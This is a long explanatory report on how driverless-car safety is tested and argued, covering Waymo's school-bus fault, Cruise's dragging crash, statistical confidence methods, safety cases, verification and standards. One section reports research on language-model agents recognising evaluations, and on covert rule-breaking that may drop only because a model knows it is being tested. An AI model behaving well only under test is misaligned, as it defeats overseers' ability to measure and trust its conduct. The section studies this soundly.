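Waymo's own staff carried out the study, but the company publishes the crash data, so others can repeat the calculation. The benchmark is harder to defend because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The study also excludes freeways, so its results do not apply to the freeway service that Waymo has since introduced.

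Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found two bodily injury claims, where they would have expected 26 from human drivers. Two claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. They are consistent with a long-run average of up to about seven over that distance, so the reduction could be 92%, as observed, or only a little over 70%.

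This record does not establish how often the cars kill people. At the 2013 death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so they would have a better than even chance of driving that far without a death.

The fleet is approaching RAND's figure of 275 million miles. According to NHTSA, it passed 100 million in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 235 million by the start of November 2026, and probably more if the fleet kept growing. But RAND's figure applies only if no one dies in those miles. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another car. RAND's death rate ignores fault, so an assessor applying it strictly must count this death, which raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. An assessor who excludes the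 death because Waymo was not to blame would need a human benchmark that also excludes such deaths.

RAND's calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system. The software release with the school-bus fault was in general use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles. The 100 million miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault, because the earlier software did not have it. Waymo also drove these miles with the public already in its cars and on the roads around them, so the record could not have informed the decision to start the service.

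### A low injury rate alongside a repeated failure

The school-bus incidents are consistent with the crash comparisons, because an illegal pass that hits nobody does not appear in an injury rate. Even if some passes did cause injuries, the overall rate might hardly change. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over the distance that a fleet drives in a year, and the fleet has 80. If its cars also pass 200 school buses illegally and one pass in 100 injures a child, the total rises to 82. The fleet would then have 79.5% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 80% fewer, although two children had been hurt in a situation where the law gives them special protection.

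The absence of injuries so far is weak evidence that the passes were safe. Atlanta and Austin had recorded 26 passes by 10 December 2025, when Waymo stated in its recall report that none had led to a collision. If each pass carried the same independent risk, 26 passes without an injury would rule out only an injury rate above about 11% per pass, at 95% confidence. Waymo also argued in the report that the car's systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as it passed the bus. That is a reason to expect a much lower risk, but 26 passes are too few to confirm it.

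Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and the Austin district had mailed them more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that number, so its cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than 0.3% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. Nobody has published that share, and Peña's claim that the updated cars outperform human drivers depends on it.

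A fleet's failures can also repeat, because every car runs the same software and is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move, and Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. If a human driver had misjudged the truck, that would have been little evidence that the next driver would too.

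### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known failure of a driverless taxi involved Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

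Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had failed to locate the woman. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify or track them as part of a person.

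Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. The manoeuvre became dangerous only because a person was under the car and the system had misclassified the impact. The car could have passed separate tests of its responses to a side impact and to a pedestrian without either test covering this combination.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told NHTSA that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer relying on ordinary driving would need 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such crash. If someone had thought to write a simulation of a person trapped under the car, it could have produced the situation in minutes.

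### Other recalls and collisions

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026. The first was because a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a temporary measure, but was still developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The second, in June, was because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could update the software. In both cases the company reduced the ODD first, which protects the public sooner than retraining and retesting the driving policy.

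A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why an incident alone may not reveal a fault. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. A car at 17 mph needs about 6 metres to stop, according to Ghazal and colleagues' stopping formula. If the girl appeared closer than that and the car had no room to swerve, braking could not have prevented the collision. At 10 mph the car would have needed only 3 metres, so investigators also have to consider whether it should have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

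Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has also found faults in service. In May 2025 it recalled 270 vehicles after one collided with a car in Las Vegas because its software had wrongly predicted what the approaching car would do. In December it recalled 332 vehicles that could cross the centre line near intersections. The school-bus fault, the Las Vegas crash and the collisions with the towed truck all began with a wrong prediction about another road user. Testers who replay fixed traffic may miss such errors if the other vehicles always behave as the software expects.

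### What incident records leave out

The number of incidents counted depends heavily on who looks for them. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant police chief for the school district said that no Austin bus driver had reported the Waymo cars. The district found the violations only by reviewing its camera footage. A district without such cameras might have reported none. The published counts of the school-bus problem also cover different things.

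| Count | What it covers | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Illegal passes in Atlanta, May to November 2025 | Atlanta's school district |
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo |
| 19 | Violations in Austin from August to 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district |
| 24 | Violations in Austin from August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Austin's school district |
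| 8 | Austin citations listed in the filing that opened the recall query | NHTSA, as Bot Mutiny reports |

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but companies usually do not have to report an illegal manoeuvre that does not result in a crash. NHTSA also relaxed the crash-reporting rules in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes. Waymo lets the public read its descriptions of crashes, but Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, marked the descriptions in its 2025 reports as confidential.

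A report can also be false. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA after the San Francisco crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cameras on the car had recorded what happened, but regulators needed access to the footage.

The largest gap in the public record is that companies rarely publish the scenarios a release passed, how long they searched for failures or how they judged the runs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether testing missed a fault later found in service because of a missing scenario, an inaccurate simulator, a poor failure criterion or a search that stopped too soon. In a letter of December 2025, NHTSA demanded Waymo's tests, simulations and results relating to school buses, so the agency may be able to tell in that case.

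An incident in service proves that the failure was possible, but not that the testers were careless, because even a careful team can miss a combination of conditions that occurs once in 50 million miles. The school-bus fault is harder to attribute to bad luck, since stopped school buses are common, the law on them is clear, and the cars repeated the offence within weeks of the August release. Judging the testers fairly would still require knowing what they tried and which faults they repaired before release, and the public record does not include those repaired faults.

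## How long a test result stays valid

A test result describes one version of a system in one set of conditions, and both can change soon after release. Developers retrain the policy, operators open service in new cities, and other drivers learn how the self-driving cars behave. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Other guidelines accept evidence from before a change, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) notes in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they don't specify how much weight to give it, which risks over-optimistic claims.

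### What retraining can change

An engineer who corrects a line of hand-written braking code can work out when that line runs, but retraining a neural network adjusts weights that contribute to many decisions. Suppose a car brakes too late for pedestrians at dusk, and training on such scenes makes its network more sensitive to dim, upright shapes. The car might then start braking for signposts on fast roads, although none of the new training scenes contained a signpost.

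Two cases from earlier sections fit this pattern. In the *DREAMTEST* experiments, the final humanoid controller failed in hundreds of situations that the training log had recorded as passes, though some of these changes from pass to fail were probably due to chance. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a software update.

Retraining a driving policy can make the car less safe even if the new policy produces fewer dangerous plans. Suppose the old policy produces 100 dangerous plans per million miles and a runtime monitor stops 90 of them, leaving 10. The retrained policy produces only 40, but the monitor is worse at recognising them, so it stops 25 and leaves 15. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it protects. Developers therefore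 have to test the policy and monitor together again after retraining.

Developers usually check a new version with regression tests, which repeat the tests they ran on earlier versions. These show whether an old failure has returned and whether the new version still handles the situations that the old one did. They do not give an unbiased estimate of the new version's failure probability. According to *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance*, the estimate is biased because developers made their changes in response to the earlier test results.

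Imagine a car that fails on 0.5% of trips, each time for a different unusual reason. A tester runs 1,000 random trips and sees five failures, and the developer fixes only the causes of those five. The same 1,000 trips now produce no failures, and the 3/*n* rule would put the failure probability below 0.3%. The true probability is still close to 0.5%, because the developer has removed only five of many causes. A new set of 1,000 random trips would have less than a 1% chance of producing no failures.

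### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A developer who updates a car every few weeks can build up a long record only if some evidence from earlier versions still counts after an update. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) use CBI to carry some of that evidence forward. The assessor states a confidence, φ, that the new version is no less safe than the old one. CBI then gives the lowest confidence in the new version that is consistent with this statement, the assessor's other beliefs and the test results.

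The result depends on how the assessor defines φ. Suppose a company replaces a controller with one built by a better process. Past projects show that when one product of each process is picked at random, the product of the better process is at least as safe in a fraction φ of cases. Under this assumption, a very long failure-free record for the old controller can reduce confidence in the new one. In one example, the guaranteed confidence rose until the old system had handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then fell. This happens because such a record shows that the old controller is exceptionally safe, while the assumption still allows a sceptic to believe that the new one is an ordinary product of the better process and less safe than the old one.

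Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. It says that however safe the old version turns out to be, the new one is at least as safe with probability φ. As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence that the new version's failure probability is no higher than *b* approaches

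φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Here *n* is the number of failure-free runs of the new version and ε is the engineering goal. This is the CBI formula for a single system, with confidence in the improvement replacing prior confidence that the system meets its goal.

Take the farm vehicle from the section on failure-free runs, which has a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and needs to support a claim of one in 1,000. An assessor who is 50% confident that the new version meets the goal, and ignores the old one, needs about 3,270 failure-free miles for 95% confidence in the claim. Now suppose the old version has an extremely long clean record and the assessor is 90% confident in the improvement. Before the new version has driven at all, the guaranteed confidence is already 90%. It reaches 95% after about 830 miles:

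0.9 × 0.9999⁸³⁰ = 0.828

0.1 × 0.999⁸³⁰ = 0.044

0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044) = 0.95

The old version's record reduces the driving needed by about three-quarters. But a new version that fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 miles would have a 44% chance of completing 830 miles without a failure, so most of the final confidence comes from the assumed improvement. If *n* is zero, the formula reduces to φ, so even an endless record for the old version cannot raise confidence in an untested new one above φ. An assessor who started with φ at 95% would need no new driving. The paper gives the confidence only for an endless record for the old version, not for a finite one.

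### What would justify an assumption of improvement

The strongest case that Salako and colleagues describe is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only prevent unsafe actions, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed, so its failure probability cannot be higher, whatever the old system's was. Some doubt remains because an added safety device occasionally causes harm, for example by braking when it should not.

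Repairing known defects is a weaker case, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would limit φ according to how often repairs to similarly complex systems, with similar approval procedures, had made them less reliable. Retraining a learned policy is weaker still, because the new policy may fail where the old one did not. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which may not make it safer.

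For a learned policy, the best support for φ would probably be the developer's own record of updates. If 20 comparable updates had all left the car at least as safe as before, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 86% of such updates do. But it is hard to establish that each update did so, because fatal crashes are too rare to compare between versions. Minor failures might be common enough to compare, but an update could reduce them while making fatal crashes more likely.

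Confidence also declines over a series of updates. If each of ten updates independently has a 95% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none made the car worse is about 60%. New operating evidence can offset this decline, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave combining evidence across several changes to future work.

### New places, seasons and traffic

The failure probability can change even if the software does not, because it is an average over the conditions in which the system operates. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, writes the failure probability per mile as a weighted sum. If ψᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition *i* and θᵢ is the failure probability per mile in that condition, the overall probability is

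Σ ψᵢθᵢ

In the following invented example, a company moves a car with an unchanged policy from one city to another.

| Condition | Failures per million miles | Share of miles in the first city | Share of miles in the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads, daylight | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Dry roads, night | 3 | 19% | 30% |
| Snow | 40 | 1% | 10% |
| All conditions | | 1.8 failures per million miles | 5.5 failures per million miles |

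The overall failure rate triples, although the car performs as well in each condition as it did before. If the company had treated the first city's rate as a property of the car, it would have expected a failure about every 560,000 miles in the second city, but it would have had one about every 180,000 miles.

A clean record can be even more misleading. Suppose the company doesn't know the separate rates, and the car has driven a million miles in the first city without a failure. The 3/*n* rule limits the failure rate there to three per million miles. In the worst case, all the remaining risk is in snow. Snow is ten times as common in the second city, so the limit there is 30 per million miles. In general, the company has to multiply the old limit by the largest factor by which any condition has become more common. If it never snowed in the first city, the record sets no limit on the failure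 rate in the second.

Popov objects that the usual Bayesian calculations, including CBI, treat all miles as alike. This could be defended if future miles have the same mix of conditions as past ones, but Popov considers that difficult to justify and even more difficult to enforce. He therefore estimates the failure probability separately for each condition and treats the mix as uncertain too. In some of his examples, which he describes as contrived, the predicted failure probability rises above the assessor's initial estimate even though the car has had no accidents. This could happen if the driving shows that a dangerous condition is more common than the assessor had assumed. His method requires the operator to record the conditions of each mile, and dividing the evidence by condition may leave very little for rare ones.

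The same sum can favour the tester when hard situations are more common in the tests than in service, as in a test environment that Salako and colleagues describe. If each kind of situation takes the same form in both, the system should fail at least as often in the tests as in service, so an upper limit on its failure rate in the tests also applies to service. In the example, a limit established in the snowy city would hold in the milder one. This works only if testers know which situations are hard for the system. With a learned policy, they may be wrong, because a scene that looks easy to a person may cause the network to fail.

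A test result from one season or city may not hold in another. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and add that one test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. Waymo's safety method calls for reassessing risk and readiness when the company starts driving in another city or adds a vehicle platform, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

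A growing fleet changes its own surroundings, because its cars meet each other more often. Suppose a car passes 1,000 others on each trip, and two cars from the same fleet dangerously mispredict each other's actions once in ten million meetings. If the fleet makes up 0.1% of traffic, that is one failure in ten million trips. At 5% of traffic, it is one in 200,000. Early tests with a few cars would have included few such meetings.

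Other road users may also adapt, for instance by edging forward once they know the car gives way. If the car mishandles one in 100 such encounters, and the encounters increase from one in every 100,000 trips to one in every 1,000, the resulting failures increase from one in every ten million trips to one in every 100,000. But Bishop and colleagues suggest that roads may become safer for driverless cars as more of the other vehicles are driverless.

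### Systems that can recognise a test

A test also loses its value if the system behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Researchers now study whether language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can recognise tests without being programmed to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary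 conversations.

A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI examined this link in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that it explained part of the fall, and they did not establish how much.

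An agent that recognises only some tests as tests could still seriously distort the result. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but does something harmful in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%. If the agent recognises all real tasks as real, its failure rate in service would be 5%. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 5%.

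These experiments involved language models from 2025 and are not evidence that driving controllers recognise tests. A driving policy may respond differently to simulated and real camera images simply because the images differ, without recognising a test. However, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a limit that does not depend on the kind of system: a finite assessment alone cannot bound conduct after the assessment ends.

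### Extending service in stages

Operators can respond to all three problems by continuing to collect evidence after release and expanding deployment only as far as that evidence supports. In a set of slides, Strigini (2025) shows why early caution is worthwhile. Suppose analysts estimate the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance of a mishap on the first mission is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the estimate may be wrong. After 500 missions without a mishap, the chance on the next mission would be about seven in a million, because a system with the higher rate would probably have had a mishap by then.

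Bishop and colleagues call the staged approach "confidence bootstrapping". Each period of safe operation justifies a limited further period, which provides the evidence for the next. They calculate how much longer the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than trying to show that it will be safe for its whole life.

In their simplest version, the assessor states a probability, *P*, that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, let *q* be its chance of a mishap on each trip. After *m* trips without a mishap, the probability of completing another *km* trips safely is

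[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*m* + *km*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*m*]

Since the assessor doesn't know *q*, CBI uses the value that makes this probability lowest. With *P* at 92%, *m* at 1,000 and *k* at 5, that value is about one mishap in 2,700 trips. A system with that mishap rate had a 69% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips safely, but would probably have a mishap in the next 5,000. Even so, the formula gives slightly more than 95% confidence that those 5,000 trips will be safe. If they are, the total of 6,000 safe trips supports a prediction about another 30,000.

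The table gives the value of *P* that Bishop and colleagues require for 95% confidence.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Required probability that the system has no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

Short extensions need much less prior confidence than long ones. For an extension to 100 times the past operation, the past record adds almost nothing. The first trips have no past record at all, so with *P* at 92%, the guaranteed chance of completing them safely is only 92%. An operator who considers that too low would have to start with extra protection, such as human safety drivers.

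A growing fleet uses up its permitted trips sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the permitted period in calendar time is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. With *k* at 5, one safe year supports about another 17 months, compared with another five years for a fleet of constant size. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that operate safely for two years. That record would cover another ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but only about ten months if the operator started adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the period at 15 months or more.

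### Where confidence bootstrapping applies

The method suits a vehicle with a simple task in a controlled place, such as a lorry in an open-pit mine, where a simple and thoroughly checked safety system may have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a car for public roads has no such faults, so for early road tests they replace "no faults" with a very low accident rate. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence that the test period will have no accidents. If one car drives for a month without an accident, the assessor can justify running three cars the next month. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km each. Beyond that, even a car that meets the assumed rate has a noticeable chance of an accident.

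In the simplest version of the method, a single mishap removes all confidence in the system, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, since a car that should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres is very unlikely to have one in its first 100,000. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the method does not yet include a way to continue after one.

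Each stage also has to resemble the next. If five cars drive safely in a dry city, that supports adding more cars there, but not sending them into snow. A software update raises the same question as any other new version, and Bishop and colleagues have not yet combined their method with the work on unconditional improvement. Until someone does, it would be prudent to roll out each significant update in its own stages, starting with a small part of the fleet.

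Those stages may have to be long. Suppose a fault would cause 1.3 violations a week if a city's whole fleet had the update, about the rate at which Waymo's cars received school-bus citations in Austin. If the operator installs the update in 5% of the cars and waits two weeks, it has only a 12% chance of seeing a violation. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 46 weeks, assuming someone records every violation. The operator could shorten the wait by sending the updated cars past schools more often than usual, but it would then have to correct for the extra school trips when estimating how often the cars fail in ordinary service.

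## How safety cases and regulations use test results

Before putting a driverless vehicle into service, a developer must combine the results of searches, simulations, track tests and road trips into one judgement. Developers usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians at the library crossing". The evidence consists of records that someone else can inspect, such as test logs, and the argument explains why the evidence justifies the claims. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and railways and nuclear operators also use them.

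### A safety case for a campus shuttle

A hypothetical shuttle with a learned policy carries passengers around a 3-kilometre loop on a university campus. Its operational design domain (ODD) is that loop in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 18 km/h. The operator and the university agree that "acceptably safe" means at most one injury per 100,000 trips.

The developer runs an adversarial search on a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A genetic algorithm varies the pedestrian's starting time and walking speed, the position of the van and the speed of the shuttle. In 2,000 runs the shuttle never comes within a metre of the pedestrian. The result directly supports this claim:

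*Version 4.2 of the driving software, in this simulator, stayed at least a metre from the pedestrian in all 2,000 runs that this algorithm chose from these parameter ranges.*

To conclude from this claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe in its ODD, the developer also needs the claims in the table. All the figures are invented.

| Further claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
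| The search would probably have found a fault | It found the planted fault in all 29 altered copies of the software, so its power against such faults is at least 90% | The real fault is harder to trigger than the planted ones |
| The scenarios cover the encounters on the loop | 3,000 recorded laps by a human driver contained no type of encounter missing from the list | Term begins and students arrive on electric scooters |
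| A pass in the simulator means a pass on the road | 300 randomly drawn crossings, staged with a dummy, produced no false pass | The sensors detect the dummy more easily than a child in a dark coat |
| The failure criteria include every serious harm | A hazard analysis | The analysts overlooked a harm |
| The policy rarely fails in ordinary service | In 30,000 trips with the monitor switched off, an attendant never had to prevent an injury | The attendant reacted so early that some failures never developed |
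| The runtime monitor stops most dangerous plans | It stopped at least 90% of the dangerous plans that engineers fed to it | The policy's own mistakes are harder to recognise |
| The evidence still applies | The operator retests every update and suspends service in heavy rain | Someone changes a sensor without telling the testers |

For the hazard analysis, a team lists the ways the shuttle could hurt someone and traces each one to its causes. A standing passenger could fall when the shuttle brakes, or a door could close on a coat before the shuttle moves off. The pedestrian search could not detect either harm. A policy that braked violently whenever anyone came near the kerb would pass the search but throw its passengers to the floor. Once the team has noticed this, the developer can add a braking limit to the failure criteria and rerun the search.

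The claims about the policy and the monitor can be combined by multiplication. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 clean trips put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the policy's failure rate. If the monitor stops at least nine in ten of those failures, the policy causes an injury on no more than one in 100,000 trips, which just meets the target. This calculation assumes that the monitor stops the policy's own failures as reliably as it stopped the engineers' examples.

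The adversarial search adds no number to this calculation, but it is useful where the ordinary trips provide little evidence. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 10,000, the 30,000 trips contain about three such encounters. Three encounters without a failure would be consistent with a policy that fails in 63% of such encounters. The search tested that situation 2,000 times, and the planted faults and staged crossings give some reason to take the result seriously.

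Doubts about individual claims add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven claims in the table, the probability that all seven are true could be as low as 65%. The developer can strengthen the weakest claim, or arrange the evidence so that the conclusion still holds if one claim is false. The shuttle's low speed does this because it reduces the harm from a collision, whatever the cause.

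### Proving a property for every input

Testers can try only some inputs, but formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range. A well-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

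Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property concerns another aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. They proved that none of the 42 networks to which the property applied would ever rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice in that situation.

Each network has 300 hidden neurons. A neuron is on if its input is positive, and passes that input on. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property, leaving neurons undecided for as long as it can and ruling out large groups of patterns together. If it rules out every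 pattern, no violating input exists. Reluplex found a violating input for a different property, and some of its checks ran out of time.

The proof covers the network's advice but not the rest of the flight. If a sensor reports that the other aircraft is 5,000 feet away when it is 1,600 feet away, the network receives the wrong input, and the aircraft may collide even though the theorem is true. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could make networks misclassify images even when a verifier had declared those networks robust.

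Proofs are harder for a policy that drives by camera, because nobody can write down an inequality that separates images containing a pedestrian from images without one. Researchers usually prove something narrower, such as that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one chosen image change slightly. Network size limits these narrower proofs less than it did when Corso and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and almost none will be a slightly altered copy of an image used in a proof.

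Recent work has also examined whether verifiers are correct. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain known violations that were hard to find, and used them to expose bugs in well-known verifiers. In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues presented a formally verified proof checker, which lets a user check a verifier's result without trusting the verifier. This makes the proof more reliable but does not close the gap between its mathematical model and real road conditions.

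### Limiting harm from faults that nobody found

A runtime monitor can prevent harm from a fault that no test revealed, because it reacts to a dangerous situation whatever caused it. The shuttle's monitor could be a single rule that applies the brakes whenever the clear distance ahead falls to

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *b* the deceleration. At 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, *d* is 2.5 + 4.2 = 6.7 metres. It follows that the shuttle will stop before it reaches a stationary object, whatever the neural network had planned.

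This proof also depends on its model. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 8.75 metres to stop and overruns by about two. The formula assumes the object is stationary, so it does not cover a cyclist riding towards the shuttle. The monitor also has to detect the object. If it uses the same camera and detector as the policy, both will miss the same pedestrian, and a monitor that stopped 90% of dangerous plans in tests may stop none of the plans that result.

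A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Suppose the policy produces 100 dangerous plans per million trips, the highest rate consistent with the supervised trips, and each would injure someone if carried out. Suppose also that one emergency stop in 500 injures a standing passenger. The table compares two monitor settings.

| Setting | Dangerous plans missed | False alarms | Injuries from emergency stops | Total injuries |
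|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops 90% of dangerous plans | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 12 |
| Stops 99% of dangerous plans | 1 | 50,000 | 100 | 101 |

The most sensitive setting is no better than having no monitor. Even the middle setting exceeds the target of ten injuries per million trips once injuries from the monitor's own stops are counted, which the earlier calculation left out. A developer who reports only a monitor's detection rate omits these injuries, which an assessor also needs to know about. The operator could make emergency stops much less dangerous by seating every passenger and fitting seat belts.

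### Three standards for automated vehicles

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case as a whole. It lists the topics and known pitfalls that the case has to address and requires an independent assessment. Developers choose their own tests and have to explain why these are enough, as the standard does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles. They also have to define safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that would show if a claim were false. For the shuttle, one indicator could be how often a pedestrian comes within a metre of it.

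ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a detector mistakes a reflection on a wet road for an obstacle. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testers check that the system can handle the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones using methods such as random variation and long road trials. The developer has to justify a target for this search and show that the residual risk is acceptable.

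ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. The developer has to specify what the data must contain, show that the data meet those requirements, and build a safety argument for the component that supports the vehicle's safety case. The document is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard.

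An assessor would use the three documents to raise different objections to the shuttle's clean search. Under ISO 21448, a search over four parameters of one familiar crossing is good evidence about a known hazard but very little evidence about unknown ones. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the assessor would check whether the images used to test the pedestrian detector included people half hidden by vans. Under UL 4600, the assessor would look for the argument that connects the search to the claim about the whole loop. A developer could satisfy all three and still run an unsafe shuttle if the assessor accepted a weak argument, because none of the documents supplies a measurement that determines whether the shuttle is safe.

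### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a person in the car to take over. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and an approval from one country that applies the regulation is valid in the others that do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put this regulation into law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

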